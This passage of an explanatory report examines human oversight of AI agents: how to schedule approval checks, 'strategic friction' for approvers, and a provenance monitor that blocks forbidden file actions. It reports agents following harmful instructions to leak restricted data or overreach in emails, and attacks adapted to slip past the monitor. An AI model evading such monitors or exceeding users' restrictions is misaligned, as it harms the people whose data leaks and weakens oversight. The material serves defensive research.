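| Check after every | Number of checks | Chance of an error between checks | Expected total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 12 | 10% | 486 s |
| 2 steps | 6 | 19% | 421 s |
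| 3 steps | 4 | 27% | 414 s |
| 4 steps | 3 | 34% | 419 s |
| 6 steps | 2 | 47% | 439 s |
| 12 steps | 1 | 72% | 492 s |

Checking every step wastes time on good work, while checking only at the end means redoing too much. Four checks are best here. The best number falls as the agent becomes more reliable and rises with the work needed to repeat the task.

In an experiment with 48 people, Zhou and colleagues compared intermediate checks placed by their model with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. This supports adding a few checks to an agent that otherwise works alone, but the experiment didn't test whether a product that prompts for every action could safely drop most of its prompts.

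Scheduling checks to save time is also better suited to accidental errors than to manipulation. The simplified calculation assumes that people find every error when they check and that the agent can redo the work. But an email can't be unsent, so a person has to approve it before it goes out, regardless of when the schedule calls for a check. Even a well-timed check doesn't help if the preview hides the harmful paragraph.

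### Making people stop and think

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that relying on agents erodes the skills and attention people need to supervise them. One remedy they propose is "strategic friction", which adds mental work at selected points. A person might record their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, or decide whether to see it at all. A prompt might ask what assumption the approval rests on. Before a serious action, the agent might have to wait for explicit verification, or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

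Some of these are cognitive forcing functions, interventions at the moment of decision that make people think analytically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such functions can reduce overreliance on AI advice. That is encouraging, but accepting advice differs from approving tool calls repeatedly throughout the day. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that judges its approval prompts by user satisfaction might remove a feature that works. Their position paper draws together earlier research but doesn't test whether strategic friction helps approvers catch harmful actions.

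Asking "Are you sure?" would probably do little for the purchasing manager, because she can answer yes after checking only the delivery date. It might work better to ask her, before she sees the draft, what the reply should tell the supplier. She would type "the delivery date", and a list of competitors' prices would then be an obvious addition. Nobody seems to have tested this for agent emails, and Yan's results suggest it might not work, since people who had chosen rules beforehand still approved most of the overreach they saw.

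The main objection to friction is that extra steps become routine too. Someone who has to justify 60 approvals a day will soon paste the same sentence each time. A second dialog box appears as often as the first, so people may learn to ignore it, as they do repeated security warnings. Varying the question might slow this loss of attention, but it wouldn't make the answers thoughtful.

Adding friction to every prompt also takes a lot of time. An extra 20 seconds on each of 100 prompts would add about 33 minutes. If a sandbox reduced the number of prompts to 16, the same friction would add just over five minutes, and the person would have less opportunity to develop a habit of approving them. Mitchell and colleagues likewise treat attention as a scarce resource and recommend reserving it for decisions that need human judgement.

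They also suggest measures that don't depend on the approver's judgement at the time, such as breaks, rotating staff, and planting known errors to see whether people catch them. Planted errors could show when friction has become routine, but only slowly. If someone gets one test a day and catches 10 of 20 in a month, the 95% range for their true catch rate is about 28% to 72%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an employer could use this data to judge workers' performance.

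### Blocking before the prompt

Hossain and colleagues took the opposite approach and had software block forbidden actions before anyone was asked to approve them. Their monitor supplies the facts for the ledger described earlier but can also work without a person. It records which files the agent reads and writes, and treats each new file as derived from all its inputs. When the agent tries to send report.csv, the monitor traces the file back to raw invoice rows and checks this against the user's restriction to totals only.

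The monitor labels each action "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". Hossain and colleagues tested it on 120 forbidden and 120 harmless actions. It identified 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It did better on violations evident from the call itself (38 of 40) than on those that depended on earlier events (69 of 80). It flagged five harmless actions as violations and returned "unknown" for two others.

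In a separate test, two small language models acted as agents, each in 120 runs with a harmful instruction and 120 without. An automatic approver accepted everything, or the monitor blocked violations and unknowns:

| | Harmful effects without monitor | With monitor | Harmless tasks completed without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
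| Agent B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The monitor prevented 88% of the harmful effects for each agent, and each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks. These are strong results, but the runs repeated only 24 attack scenarios, and the monitor had a complete record of the agents' actions. When the record had gaps, the agents finished only 76.7% of the harmless tasks, because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess. When the attacks were adapted to evade the monitor, 12 of the first agent's harmful actions got through instead of six.

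Small error rates also matter when almost every request is harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions like those in the first test are forbidden. Blocking every action labeled a violation or unknown would stop about $100 \times 113/120 \approx 94$ of the forbidden actions, along with $9{,}900 \times 7/120 \approx 578$ harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing. In this example, that would turn about 165 of the wrongful blocks into prompts. People would also be asked about roughly five forbidden actions, so the benefit would depend on how often they refused those.

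The monitor also needs a restriction to enforce. Without comparing against the user's rule, it detected only 30 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier events. The auditor's file breaks an explicit instruction, but the purchasing manager never told her agent to keep competitors' prices secret. To block her reply, the monitor would need an existing company rule about confidential prices.

### Where the remedies act

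The remedies affect different parts of the chain from visible to refused:

| Remedy | Part of the chain it changes | What can still pass without human review |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or automatic screening | Bypasses the chain for most actions; may leave more attention for reading the rest | Actions inside the boundary, or harmful ones the classifier allows |
| Reusable permissions | Bypasses the chain for actions a rule covers | Harmful content in an action that fits the rule |
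| Better timing | Reading and recognition, by asking when an error is easier to find | Steps between checks |
| Friction | Reading and recognition, by requiring some thought | Nothing new, but people may answer by habit |
| Monitor that blocks | Bypasses the chain for detected violations | Missed violations, and harms that no rule forbids |

Safeguards give users the least help with refusing an action. A sandbox or a monitor can make refusal unnecessary, but a user in a hurry can still click "Allow" after recognising a problem.

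None of the remedies for attention makes a truncated preview show more. In the invented example near the beginning, approvers with a truncated preview stopped 9% of harmful requests. If friction raised the chance of reading the telling content from 0.5 to 0.9, they would stop

$$0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.162,$$

or about 16%. Full-content display without friction would reach 22.5% if people read as carefully as before. Together, the two would reach 40.5%, because people would be reading more carefully and the harmful paragraph would be there to read.
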